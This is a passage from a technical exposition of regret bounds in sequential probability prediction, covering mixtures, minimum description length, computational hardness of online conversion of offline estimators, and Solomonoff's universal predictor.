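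For countable classes, discrete minimum description length predicts with whichever model currently has the largest product of weight and likelihood. This can fall far behind the mixture. For example, let model i, for i from 1 to N − 1, assign probability 1 to the sequence whose only 1 is at position i, and let model N assign probability 1 to the sequence of all zeros. Let the weights be nearly equal but decrease slightly with i, and suppose that every symbol is 0.

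The predictor starts with model 1, which wrongly forecasts a 1 at the first position. It then switches to model 2, which makes the same mistake at the second position, and so on until only model N is left. With N = 1,000, it makes 999 wrong forecasts, each with probability 1. The mixture's total log loss is about ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats.

In the example, the number of mistakes grows like 1/w, where w is the weight of the correct model, while the mixture's loss grows like ln(1/w). Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter proved in 2005 that if the source belongs to the class, the total expected squared error of minimum description length predictors is finite, but with a bound of order 1/w. They showed that a bound of this order can be sharp even when the class contains only coin-flip models. The models in the example are unusual because their differences become apparent only when it is too late to prevent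 the mistakes. Hutter notes that in practice most versions of minimum description length often perform about as well as Bayesian mixtures.

### When some mixture is good enough

For any class that contains the source, a mixture over the class can come close to the best possible predictor. Barron and colleagues recall a classical result that, for a fixed horizon, a mixture over the class achieves the smallest worst-case expected regret against the source, though in some classes only a sequence of mixtures approaches it. A forecaster can find such a mixture for every horizon n and average them with weights 1/((n+1)(n+2)), as in the mixture over horizons. The average is still a mixture over the original class, and at every length n its worst-case expected regret is at most 2 ln(n+2) above the best possible value, apart from an arbitrarily small constant. For a finite alphabet, this argument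 needs no assumption about the size or structure of the class.

The bound does require the source to be in the class. For each infinite binary sequence s, consider a source that copies s, but before each symbol has probability 1/2 of stopping and outputting the symbol 2 forever. Suppose one of these sources generates the data, and the predictor is the mixture that gives all sequences equal weight. The source copies one bit on average before it stops, and each copied bit adds ln 2 nats to the mixture's regret, so the expected regret is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

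Suppose the data are n bits with no 2 among them. The source whose s matches the data assigns them probability 2^(−n). A mixture assigns them 2^(−n) times the total weight of the sources that match. These total weights sum to 1 over the 2^n possible strings, so for some string the total is at most 2^(−n). Every mixture over this class therefore has a worst-case regret of at least n ln 2, or 69.3 nats at n = 100.

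A predictor outside the set of mixtures avoids this. It treats the bits as fair, gives the first 2 a probability of 1/(t+1) at position t, and predicts only 2s after that. For n ≥ 2 its regret is at most ln(n(n+1)/2), which is 8.5 nats at n = 100. The mixtures fail because every model in the class, and therefore any average of them, gives high probability to the 2s starting almost immediately.

Daniil Ryabko has studied this question for arbitrary classes, mostly in terms of long-run average loss per symbol. He proved that when the source is in the class, some mixture over countably many members always attains the best worst-case value. He also showed that when the source is outside the class and the comparator is the best member, every mixture can be suboptimal. The ln(1/w) bound holds in both settings, but in a class this large, a forecaster can't give every member enough weight to make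 the bound useful.

### Unknown numbers of parameters

In a binary Markov chain of order r, the probability of the next symbol depends on the previous r symbols, so the chain has 2^r parameters, one for each context. If a forecaster runs a separate Krichevsky–Trofimov rule in each context, a context that occurs n_c times adds at most (1/2) ln n_c + ln 2 to the regret. For order 2 and 1,000 predictions, the total regret is at most 13.8 nats. The forecaster often doesn't know which order to use, but it can mix over all orders with weights 2^(−r−1), which adds at most 2.1 nats when the best chain has order 2.

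Simple classes often predict better at first, while complex ones catch up once there is enough data to fit their parameters. An ordinary mixture is guaranteed to predict nearly as well as the better class over the whole sequence, but switching between classes at the right time could do better. The switch distribution that Grünwald and Roos describe mixes over all possible switching times i with weights 1/(i(i+1)). Its loss exceeds the loss from the best switching time in hindsight by at most about 2 ln n, and better weights reduce this excess to order ln ln n.

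Even with mixing, regret can be large for a class with many parameters. A binary chain of order 10 has 1,024 contexts. If 1,000 symbols all fall in different contexts, the separate rules predict each one with probability 1/2, which is no better than the uniform predictor. The (k/2) ln n rate is informative only when n is much larger than k.

### Where logarithmic growth ends

When the number of useful parameters increases with the amount of data, regret can grow faster than any multiple of ln n. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (Aggarwal, 2026) shows this for binary outcomes that depend on an infinite sequence of past inputs. The inputs are independent random signs (±1). The log-odds of each outcome are a weighted sum of all earlier inputs, where the weight of the input j steps back is unknown but lies between −r_j and r_j. Regret here means expected regret against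 the true source, not against the best model in hindsight.

Over T predictions, the input j steps back is available T − j + 1 times. Aggarwal proves that the smallest possible worst-case regret is at most

(1/2) · sum over j of ln(1 + (T − j + 1) r_j²)

and at least a fixed fraction of this sum, where the fraction depends only on a bound on the total size of the weights. The mixture with independent Gaussian priors of standard deviation r_j attains the upper bound at every T, so it doesn't need to know the horizon.

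Each term extends the 1/√n argument to one weight. If r_j is large compared with 1/√T, the term is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of the weight's possible range to the precision with which the data determine it. If r_j is much smaller than 1/√T, the data can't determine the weight, but the weight hardly affects the predictions, so learning it adds about as much regret as ignoring it.

The total regret depends on how quickly the r_j shrink. The numbers below are in nats. The first two rows use only the leading term for large T, and the last row is an upper bound.

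| Possible size of the weights | Growth of regret | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only two are nonzero | ln T | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| r_j = e^(−j) | (ln T)²/8 | 10.6 | 23.9 |
| r_j = 1/j² | T^(1/4) | 22.2 | 70.2 |

In general, r_j = j^(−s) with s > 1 gives regret of order T^(1/(2s)), which approaches √T as s approaches 1. The regret per prediction still goes to zero, but more slowly. A simpler analysis keeps a fixed number of past inputs and counts about ln T of regret for each, which gives a bound too large by a factor of (ln T)^(1−1/(2s)).

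Even a class with one parameter can have linear regret if an adversary chooses what the forecaster must predict. Suppose the forecaster has to predict a label, 0 or 1, for each of a series of numbers between 0 and 1. Each model is certain that the label is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. An adversary can ask about the midpoint of the interval where the threshold might still lie, then reveal whichever label the forecaster thought less likely. The forecaster loses at least ln 2 each time, while some threshold fits all the labels. After 100 rounds the regret is at least 69.3 nats.

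If the forecaster knows the 100 numbers in advance, it can mix equally over the patterns of labels that the thresholds produce on them. There are only 101 such patterns, so its regret is at most ln 101, or about 4.6 nats. One parameter adds little regret when the forecaster can tell in advance which differences between models will matter. It can do this for coins because the predicted probabilities depend smoothly on the bias.

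*Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, 2026) studies a middle case. The adversary draws each question from a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution unknown to the forecaster. The labels come from a model in the class. For classes that behave as if they had d parameters, Liu and Roy's predictor has expected regret of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors. For some natural classes, they prove a lower bound that essentially matches their upper bounds. Earlier work had achieved faster rates when the forecaster knew the base distribution. For a finite class of N models, their bound of order √(T ln N/σ) is weaker than the ln N bound for an equal mixture of the models, which holds however the adversary chooses the questions.

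## The computational cost of small regret

For coin flips, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule achieves small regret using only the counts so far and one division per forecast. The mixture over horizons guarantees logarithmic extra regret for every offline estimator, but the only known general way to compute it is too slow to be practical. Hutter proved that for some estimators no fast method can match the mixture's guarantee.

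### Why the horizon mixture is slow

Computing the mixture's forecast requires summing q_s over all continuations of the past for every horizon s beyond the present. After 10 binary symbols, horizon 100 alone requires 2^90 terms, about 10^27.

There are also infinitely many horizons. With Hutter's weights, the horizons beyond S have a total weight of 1/(S+2), so leaving them out changes the probability of the past by at most that amount. But this probability may be tiny. It is only guaranteed to be at least half of 2^(−n), because the horizon-0 component has weight 1/2 and predicts uniformly. To compute it with a relative error of at most ε, Hutter's algorithm includes horizons up to about (4/ε) · 2^n. For n = 10 and a relative error of 10%, the horizons go up to 40,960, and the longest has 2^40,950 continuations.

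In general, the running time is of order |X|^((4/ε)·|X|^n), which is double-exponential in n. The last line of Hutter's proof gives a single exponential, apparently by mistake. An accuracy of 10% is good enough for prediction because it adds at most 0.11 nats to the regret.

Some estimators have shortcuts for summing over exponentially many continuations. NML for coins at length s, for example, is a weighted combination of s + 1 coins, so its sum reduces to s + 1 terms. Hutter's lower bounds show that such shortcuts don't always exist.

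### Two lower bounds

The first theorem is about polynomial-time estimators, which take at most a fixed power of the sequence length in steps. For any constants r and c, there is such an estimator for which every online predictor running in time 2^(cn) has R_n ≥ r ln n at all sufficiently large n. The mixture has regret at most 2 ln(n+2), so when r is above 2, no predictor this fast can match that bound. If the predictors are limited to polynomial time, an estimator that takes about s^4 steps on a standard model of a computer is enough.

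The estimator depends on r and c, so the theorem rules out any single multiple of ln n as a regret guarantee for all polynomial-time estimators. Each estimator could still have a predictor whose regret stays within a larger multiple of ln n, specific to that estimator.

In the second theorem, the predictor can't use the estimator's program, but it can query the probability of any sequence of any length, and each query takes one step. For every ε > 0, there is an estimator for which every predictor that runs in time 2^(εn/2) has a regret of at least (1 − ε) n ln 2. The uniform predictor makes no queries, and its regret never exceeds n ln 2. With ε = 0.01, queries made within the time limit can reduce this bound by at most 1% for that estimator.

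| Predictor's access to the estimator | Estimator's running time at length s | Predictor's running time at length n | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | polynomial in s | 2^(cn) | at least r ln n |
| Queries only | about 2^s | 2^(εn/2) | at least (1 − ε) n ln 2 |
| Queries only | any | unlimited | at most 2 ln(n+2) |

The first two rows hold for binary sequences at all sufficiently large n, and the last row is the horizon mixture.

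### Hiding a string from every fast predictor

Like the argument against a constant bound, both proofs use an estimator that gives probability 1 to a single string of each length. The extra regret therefore depends only on the probability that the predictor gives that string. These two proofs also require strings that every fast predictor fails to predict.

If a predictor has a regret of at most 36 bits at length s = 2^20, or about a million, it gives the estimator's string a probability of at least 2^(−36). By time-consistency, it gives every beginning of the string at least that probability, including the first 40 symbols. The 2^40 possible beginnings of that length have a total probability of 1, so at most 2^36 of them, or one in 16, can have a probability of 2^(−36) or more.

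If the predictor is fast, it is also easy to check whether a given beginning is among these favoured ones. The estimator's program can therefore take the first ten programs from a list of all possible programs, run them on every beginning of 40 symbols, and stop any that exceed the time limit. Each program rules out at most one beginning in 16 (the estimator ignores programs that favour more than that), so at least 6 in 16 remain. The estimator picks a string with one of the remaining beginnings, and any predictor among the ten then has a regret of more than 36 bits. The number of programs to check grows slowly with s, so every fast predictor is among them from some length on.

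The search takes very long compared with 40 symbols but not compared with a million. If the time limit is 2^(40c) steps, running the programs on 2^40 beginnings takes about 2^(40(c+1)) = s^(2(c+1)) steps, which is polynomial in s. The predictor has to forecast the first 40 symbols within 2^(40c) steps, too few to repeat the search. It has time for the search later in the sequence, but by then it has already lost the 36 bits. A predictor can achieve logarithmic regret on these estimators in time 2^(cn), with a larger multiple of ln n, by treating a longer stretch of early symbols as fair bits before looking for the string.

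Neither theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. The first proof doesn't need this assumption because the estimator has more time than the predictor. Complexity theorists use the same kind of argument to prove that some problems are solvable in time n^3 but not in time n^2.

The proof of the second theorem uses beginnings of length n and strings only slightly longer, of length s = (1 + ε)n. Here the string must also be one that none of the predictors query. A predictor that makes at most 2^(εn/2) queries on each of the 2^n beginnings can query at most 2^(n+εn/2) of the 2^(n+εn) strings, so for large n it never queries most of them. If the estimator's string is one of these, every query about length s returns 0, and the queries don't help the predictor find the string.

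### How artificial are these estimators?

Hutter calls the estimators in his proofs very artificial, because they assign certainty to strings that look random. He did not know of any practically relevant estimator that is similarly hard to convert quickly into an online predictor with small regret.

His natural test case is the triple uniform estimator behind Good–Turing. In his preliminary experiments, its probabilities seemed more robust than those from the usual smoothing heuristics, so a fast approximation to its horizon mixture would be useful.

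Prediction can also be hard when no single string is certain. Suppose each file in a collection contains the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. An offline estimator can read the whole file and check it with one multiplication. An online predictor that has seen only the product would have to factor it to predict the rest. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech et al., 2021) describes this limitation for language models, which predict text online. A standard language model computes each next-symbol probability in polynomial time, so it can't represent a distribution whose next-symbol probabilities take longer to compute.

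### The open problem

Hutter's theorems leave a gap between logarithmic and linear regret when the estimator is fast and the predictor can use its program. His main open problem is whether every polynomial-time offline estimator has a polynomial-time online predictor with R_n ≤ √n for all large n. He also states a stronger version, with regret of order (ln n)², and a weaker one, with regret of order n. The uniform predictor already achieves order n, so he probably meant regret that grows more slowly than n.

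A one-way function is easy to compute, but no fast program can find an input that produces a given output, except with negligible probability. Modern cryptography relies on such functions, though nobody has proved that they exist. If they do exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed x into a longer string g(x) that no fast program can tell apart from random bits.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) considers sequences that consist of g(x) followed by x, where the seed x has n bits and g(x) has 2n. An offline estimator can read the whole sequence, recompute g(x) from the seed, and give the sequence probability 2^(−n) if the two parts match. A fast online predictor must predict g(x) before it sees x. If it gave these 2n bits much more probability than 2^(−2n) on average, its forecasts could be used to tell g(x) from random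 bits. For a seed of 100 bits, the offline loss is 100 bits, while the fast online predictor's expected loss is about 200 bits before it reaches the seed. Mazor and colleagues prove that, for every ε > 0, the expected excess loss is at least (1 − ε)n bits for all sufficiently large n.

If one-way functions exist, the answer to Hutter's problem is therefore no. The sequences have length 3n, so the extra regret is about a third of a bit per symbol. The total grows linearly, which rules out a √n bound and any other sublinear bound. Asking only for small expected regret doesn't help, because the extra regret is already an average over the estimator's own distribution.

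A g with longer output makes the gap larger. If a 100-bit seed produces 10,000 pseudorandom bits, the offline loss is still 100 bits, and the online loss is about 10,000. As the seeds grow, the regret approaches that of uniform guessing. Hutter had asked whether a polynomial-time estimator could force such a large regret on predictors limited to queries. It can if one-way functions exist, even when the predictor has the estimator's program.

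The extra regret depends heavily on the order of the symbols. If x comes first, a predictor can treat the bits of x as fair coin flips, compute g(x), and predict the rest with certainty, so it has no extra regret.

A variation on the horizon mixture suggests that it would be very hard to prove that the answer is no without assuming one-way functions. For binary sequences, let the component for horizon s treat the first √s symbols as fair bits and follow q_s afterwards. It loses at most √s bits, or 0.69√s nats, relative to q_s at length s. Mixing these components adds at most 2 ln(n+2) nats, so the total loss stays below √n for all n above about 2,700. After n symbols, the components for all horizons from n² onwards still predict fair bits, so a single term covers them. After 100 symbols, for example, only horizons below 10,000 need sums over continuations.

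These sums still have exponentially many terms, but computing them is a well-known type of problem: adding up the outputs of a fast program over all its inputs. If every such sum were computable in polynomial time, Hutter's problem would have a positive answer. An unconditional negative answer would therefore prove that some of these sums cannot be computed in polynomial time, which complexity theorists have long believed but not proved. For logarithmic regret, the same trick still requires considering exponentially long horizons, which is why Hutter could prove a lower bound there without any assumption.

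### Codes that preserve order

A fast conversion is possible if a fast program can compute the estimator's total probability for all sequences of length s up to any given one in alphabetical order. The continuations of a given past are adjacent in this order, so their total probability is the difference of two such totals. For these estimators, the mixture with fair-bit beginnings runs in polynomial time and keeps the extra regret below √n for large n. Hutter notes that this is also a reason to want online predictors for offline tasks, since an online predictor can compute the totals in about n steps.

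Mazor and colleagues apply the idea to compressors. A code is monotone if sorting the codewords also sorts the files alphabetically. Arithmetic coding is monotone, but many other codes aren't. In a monotone code, the codewords for all files with the same beginning form one continuous range. A program can find the two ends of the range by binary search, and the size of the range gives the probability of that beginning.

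A fast monotone code yields a fast predictor whose expected log loss is no larger than the code's expected length. Conversely, a fast predictor yields a fast monotone code whose expected length is at most 2 bits more than the predictor's expected log loss. The theorem holds for each sequence length separately, so the predictor may depend on the horizon.

The code for g(x) followed by x stores only x. It is as short as possible on average and fast to encode and decode, but it isn't monotone. Mazor and colleagues also show that if one-way functions don't exist, even in a weakened form, then any good, fast code for data that a fast program can generate, monotone or not, gives a fast predictor, up to a small statistical error.

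People have built predictors from ordinary compressors by a simpler method, which Delétang and colleagues tested in 2024. For each possible next symbol, the method compares the compressed length of the past with and without that symbol added. This is naive normalization of 2^(−L), where L is the code length, and it can again accumulate a loss at every step. Code lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the ratio between two predictions is always a power of 2. For independent tosses of a coin with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the best available prediction is 2/3 to 1/3, which loses 0.014 bits per symbol on average, or 14 bits over 1,000 symbols.

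### Offline oracles and adaptively chosen inputs

*Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (Foster, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies a related conversion but uses "online" in a different sense. The data are pairs of inputs and outcomes, such as patients and treatment results. An unknown function from a known class F determines how the outcome depends on the input. An offline method fits a function to all the data so far, with a total error of at most β on those past inputs. An online method has to do well on the next input, which an adversary may choose in response to the method's earlier behaviour. This is hard because the next input may look nothing like the previous ones.

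The learner in this setting receives the inputs and the successive offline estimates but never the outcomes. Foster and colleagues show that this information is enough to bound the learner's total error when the function class F is finite. Their learner keeps every function in F that is within β of each past estimate on the inputs used to form that estimate, and it predicts with one of these functions chosen at random. Its total error is at most a constant times (β + 1) ln|F|, however many rounds there are.

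The reason is easiest to see for yes-or-no outcomes without noise, where β can be 0. If a fraction p of the remaining functions are wrong about the next input, the learner errs with probability p. The next offline estimate then eliminates all of those functions, which lowers the logarithm of the number remaining by at least p. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most ln|F|, or 13.8 for a million functions. When β is larger, a wrong function can make up to 2β mistakes before the learner discards it, which explains the factor β + 1. For some classes, no learner with this kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

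The learner needs the history to achieve this. The latest estimate may fit every past input but be wrong everywhere else, and the adversary can always choose an input where it is wrong. With N possible inputs and N functions, the error of a learner that uses only the latest estimate can grow in proportion to N rather than ln N. Remembering the earlier estimates doesn't help unless the learner also remembers the inputs.

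Like the horizon mixture, the general method is too slow because it has to track a huge number of functions. Foster and colleagues prove that this slowness is unavoidable in general if one-way functions exist. For some classes, perfect offline estimates are available (β = 0) and a slow learner makes few mistakes in total, but every polynomial-time learner is wrong in at least a quarter of the rounds on average, over any polynomial number of rounds, compared with half for random guessing.

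Conditional density estimation is an exception. The fitted function gives a complete probability distribution over outcomes for each input, and the error measures how far this distribution is from the true one. Given a fast online algorithm that works when it can see the outcomes, Foster and colleagues run it on artificial outcomes drawn from the offline estimates. If the estimated distribution is close to the true one, the artificial outcomes are nearly as good as real ones.

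An offline estimate is reliable only on inputs already in its data, so the learner waits for several later estimates and averages them before drawing the artificial outcome for an input. A longer wait makes the average more accurate but leaves the algorithm further behind the data. If the original algorithm's total error grows logarithmically, the best waiting time makes the new total error grow roughly like the square root of the number of rounds, so the average error per round goes to zero.

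This conversion requires a fast online algorithm. The classes in the hardness result have no such algorithm, even for a learner that sees every outcome. They come from a 1994 construction by Avrim Blum, who designed them to be easy to learn offline and hard to learn online.

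## Regret bounds for Solomonoff's universal predictor

If computing time doesn't matter, a forecaster can mix over far larger classes than coins or Markov chains. In 1964 Solomonoff proposed mixing over everything that a computer program could generate, which gives the universal mixture M. Leonid Levin later made the idea rigorous. On a sequence of length n, M's regret against any single computable distribution stays below a constant that doesn't depend on n, but its regret against an offline estimator can grow like ln n.

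### Programs made of coin flips

A monotone machine is an idealized computer that reads input bits one at a time and writes output symbols one at a time, without ever erasing any. If its input bits are fair coin flips, its output is random too. Take a simple machine with three rules:

- If the first bit is 0, it writes zeros forever.
- If the first two bits are 10, it writes ones forever.
- If the first two bits are 11, it copies the rest of its input.

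The output starts with 000 if the input starts with 0 or 11000, which has probability 1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32. It starts with 0000 with probability 1/2 + 1/64 = 33/64. The predicted probability of another 0 after 000 is therefore (33/64)/(17/32) = 33/34. An ordinary mixture with weight 1/2 on a source of zeros, 1/4 on a source of ones and 1/4 on a fair coin gives the same probabilities.

A universal monotone machine first reads a description of any other monotone machine and then runs that machine on the remaining bits. M(x) is the probability that the output of a universal machine starts with x when its input bits are fair coin flips. As a formula,

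M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output starts with x

where "minimal" means that no shorter beginning of p already produces x. Short programs contribute the most, because coin flips are more likely to produce them.

This is a mixture, like the three-rule machine. Every machine turns coin flips into a random source, and the weight of that source is the probability that the flips produce the machine's description. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that universal machines with random input define the same set of functions as mixtures with computable weights over all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that the coin does not have to be fair.

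Kolmogorov complexity gives a convenient choice of weights. The complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs it. A program is self-delimiting if the computer can tell where it ends. By the Kraft inequality, the values 2^(−K) sum to at most 1, so they can serve as weights. Rathmanner and Hutter define the universal mixture with these weights in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) and note that it agrees with the coin-flip definition up to a constant factor.

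M depends on the choice of universal machine, but any two versions of M differ by at most a constant factor, because each machine can simulate the other after reading a fixed number of extra bits.

### Why M is only a semimeasure

Some programs write a 0 and then either stop or run forever without writing anything more. Such a program contributes to M(0) but not to M(00) or M(01), so M(00) + M(01) is smaller than M(0). So M is a semimeasure, not a probability distribution over infinite sequences.

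No algorithm can tell in general whether a program will ever write another symbol, so none can reliably leave out the programs that get stuck. An algorithm can list all monotone machines, including those that get stuck. It can also run all programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−length) to its estimate of M(x) whenever it finds a new minimal program for x. The estimate never decreases and approaches M(x) in the limit, but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is.

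Sterkenburg explains that the larger class avoids a problem with computable predictors. A mixture over all computable distributions is not computable, so it falls outside the class it covers. Hilary Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. But a mixture over all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below is also such a semimeasure, so M belongs to the class it covers.

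### Constant regret against any computable source

Let ν be any semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. With probability 2^(−K(ν)), up to a constant factor, the coin flips start with the shortest program for ν. The remaining flips then produce an output that starts with x with probability ν(x). Other programs can only add to this, so

M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) for every sequence x

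The constant c depends on the universal machine but not on ν, x or the length of x. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* states this dominance theorem for binary sequences. For a computable distribution μ, taking logarithms gives

ln( μ(x) / M(x) ) ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + constant

This is the ln(1/w) bound for countable classes, with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). If K(μ) and the constant add up to 1,000 bits, M's total log loss is at most 1,000 bits higher than μ's on any sequence. Over a million symbols, this is at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol. Over 500 binary symbols, the bound is useless, since uniform guessing loses only 500 bits.

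No algorithm can compute K(μ), so in practice nobody knows the exact bound. Any program for μ gives an upper limit, however.

The bound also covers coins whose bias is uncomputable. Such a coin isn't in M's class, but the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule is computable and has a short program, so M's regret against the best coin exceeds the rule's regret by at most a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter use the same argument to show that M does as well as any computable mixture over a continuous class, up to a constant, even when the true source isn't computable.

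### From constant regret to convergence

Suppose that a computable source μ generates the data. By the chain rule, the logarithm of μ/M over a whole sequence is the sum of the corresponding logarithms for each next symbol. Let D_t be the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true probabilities for symbol t from M's predictions. Averaging under μ gives

D_1 + D_2 + … + D_n ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + constant

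The right-hand side does not depend on n, so even the infinite sum is finite.

The next step is an inequality between divergence and squared error. If y_a are the true probabilities of the possible next symbols a and z_a are the predicted ones, then

sum of (y_a − z_a)² ≤ sum of y_a ln(y_a / z_a)

Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* proves this inequality for any finite alphabet when both sets of probabilities sum to 1. M's predictions may sum to less than 1, but assigning the missing probability to an extra symbol that the source never produces makes both sets sum to 1. The extra symbol adds nothing to the right-hand side, so the inequality still holds for the original symbols.

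Together, the two steps show that the expected sum of M's squared prediction errors over an infinite sequence is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. Because this bound is finite, the errors tend to zero with probability 1 under μ.

Suppose K(μ) and the constant together come to 100 bits, or 69.3 nats. Then, on average, M's prediction for some symbol is off by 0.1 or more at no more than 6,930 steps, because each such step adds at least 0.01 to the total. The theorem doesn't restrict when these steps occur. A source may print zeros for a million steps and then switch to something complicated. M can learn the second part only after the switch, and K(μ) includes the description of both parts.

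Rathmanner and Hutter therefore also give a bound on future errors. After n symbols, the expected total error from then on is at most

( K(μ given the data so far) + K(n) ) ln 2 + constant

They measure error by the Hellinger distance, another measure of the distance between two distributions. In their example, the source repeats a single image whose shortest description is about a million bits long, and each image counts as one symbol. The original bound allows a total error of about 693,000. Once M has seen the image, describing the source takes only the instruction to repeat it, so the bound on the remaining error is small.

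### A sequence without randomness

A program can compute the binary digits of π, even though they look random. Suppose a 500-bit program makes the universal machine print them. The coin flips start with this program with probability 2^(−500), so M gives every beginning of the sequence at least this probability. M's total log loss on the digits therefore never exceeds 500 bits, or about 347 nats.

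Since 1 − p ≤ −ln p, the total shortfall from 1 of the probabilities M gives to the correct digits is also at most 347. Over the first million digits, the average shortfall is therefore at most 0.00035. Suppose a forecaster always guesses the digit to which M gives the higher probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, M gave the correct digit a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss on that digit is at least 1 bit. The forecaster therefore makes at most 500 wrong guesses.

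M's predictions improve unevenly. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after n ones in a row, M assigns probability 2^(−K(n)) to a zero, up to a constant factor, because a program for "n ones, then a zero" has to specify n. The round number 1,000,000 has a shorter description than 982,093, so M assigns a higher probability to a zero after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093.

After n ones, Laplace's rule gives a zero the probability 1/(n+2). These probabilities sum to infinity, and the rule's total log loss on a run of n ones grows like ln n. The numbers 2^(−K(n)) have a finite sum, as the constant bound on M's log loss requires.

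### Regret against offline estimators

The dominance theorem doesn't apply directly to offline estimators, but a mixture over horizons extends it to them.

Let (q_n) be a computable offline estimator, and let K(q) be the length of the shortest program that computes q_n(x) for every n and x. Use Hutter's variant of the horizon mixture without continuations, so that the component q̄_s gives probability zero to sequences longer than s. Give horizon s the weight 2^(−K(s)):

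ν(x) = sum over all s of 2^(−K(s)) · q̄_s(x)

This is a semimeasure, because the weights sum to at most 1. A program can approximate it from below by searching for ever shorter descriptions of each s, which can only raise the weights. To build ν, the program needs only the program for q and some fixed instructions, so K(ν) is at most K(q) plus a constant. The nth component gives a sequence x of length n the probability q_n(x), so by dominance

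M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(q)) · 2^(−K(n)) · q_n(x)

and therefore, for every sequence x of length n,

ln( q_n(x) / M(x) ) ≤ ( K(q) + K(n) ) ln 2 + constant

The input coin flips must first encode a program for the estimator, then a program for the horizon n. The remaining flips sample a sequence from q_n.

A self-delimiting description of n needs at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant. For infinitely many n it needs more than log₂ n bits, because the sum of 2^(−K(n)) over all n is finite. M's guarantee is therefore about ln n nats for such lengths, and much better for lengths with a simple description, such as powers of two.

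The weights 2^(−K(n)) are at least a constant times any computable weights w_n, so a forecaster who uses M doesn't have to choose weights. Up to a constant that depends on the weights, M does as well as the horizon mixture with Hutter's weights, with weights on powers of two only, or with any other computable weights.

The term K(n) can't be removed. Take again the estimator that gives probability 1 to n−1 zeros followed by a one. Its program is short, so K(q) is a constant. These strings exclude one another, so the probabilities M gives them sum to at most 1. A program can also approximate each of these probabilities from below. *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance* (2020) recalls the standard theorem that 2^(−K(n)) is, up to a constant factor, the largest function of n with these two properties. Hence

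M(n−1 zeros, then a one) ≤ constant · 2^(−K(n))

M's regret on this string is then K(n) ln 2, up to an additive constant, so the upper bound from the horizon mixture is exact for this estimator, apart from the constant.

### A check with conditional complexity

Known facts about Kolmogorov complexity lead to the same result. Let K(x|n) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x given n as input. Then 2^(−K(x|n)) is a universal offline estimator for sequences x of length n. Its values sum to at most 1 at each length, and they are at least a constant times the probabilities from any computable offline estimator. The constant depends on the estimator but not on n.

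Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives the chain of inequalities

K(x|n) ≤ −log₂ M(x) ≤ K(x)

where the first holds up to an additive constant. A program that outputs n, followed by a program that outputs x given n, describes x completely, so K(x) is at most K(n) + K(x|n) plus a constant. Up to constants, then,

K(x|n) ≤ −log₂ M(x) ≤ K(x|n) + K(n)

The right-hand inequality is again the regret bound, now against the universal offline estimator. The left-hand inequality means that M never beats that estimator by more than a constant. The regret from not knowing the horizon is always between 0 and K(n) bits, and both extremes occur. The entries below are in bits and leave out additive constants.

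| Sequence of length n | Universal offline estimator | M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| n zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| n−1 zeros, then a one | 0 | K(n) | K(n) |
| n typical coin flips | n | n | 0 |

Knowing n helps only with the second sequence, where it gives away the position of the one.

### Fixed sources and changing estimators

For a fixed computable source, the sum of the expected one-step divergences stays below a constant as n grows, so M's predictions converge. The bound against an offline estimator doesn't imply convergence because it contains K(n), which has no upper limit. For example, a total of log₂ n bits would be enough for a wrong forecast at positions 2, 4, 8, and every later power of 2.

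An inconsistent estimator's next-symbol probabilities also depend on the horizon, so M has no single set of them to converge to. For a fixed horizon n, if the data come from q_n, the expected sum of M's squared errors over the n steps is at most (K(q) + K(n)) ln 2 plus a constant.

When the estimator predicts zeros followed by a single one, nearly all of M's loss falls on the last symbol. After a long run of zeros, M gives another zero a probability close to 1. If n is a typical number near a million, K(n) is at least about 20 bits, and M loses about that much when the one arrives. The average loss per symbol is tiny, but on the last symbol, where the forecast matters, M's probability is too low by a factor of about a million.

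For many estimators, M's regret is much smaller than the general bound. Naive normalization loses half a bit per symbol on the estimator with two alternating coins, but M's regret against it is at most a constant at every length, because M dominates each coin. M's regret against NML for coins is also bounded by a constant, because M dominates the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, which stays within 0.35 nats of NML. Regret of order ln n requires an estimator whose predictions change with the horizon so that no single computable predictor has bounded regret against it.

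### Solomonoff's normalization

M's predictions for the next symbol sum to less than 1, so M isn't strictly an online predictor. Solomonoff turned it into one by naive normalization. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) notes that other normalizations exist but calls this one the most attractive philosophically and technically.

Normalizing a semimeasure never increases its log loss, so normalized M satisfies every regret bound above and, as Hutter (2005) points out, the same bound on total squared error. Normalization can still increase the squared error at a single step. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and M gives 0.89 and 0.01, normalization changes the predictions to about 0.989 and 0.011, which roughly doubles the squared error from 0.008 to 0.016.

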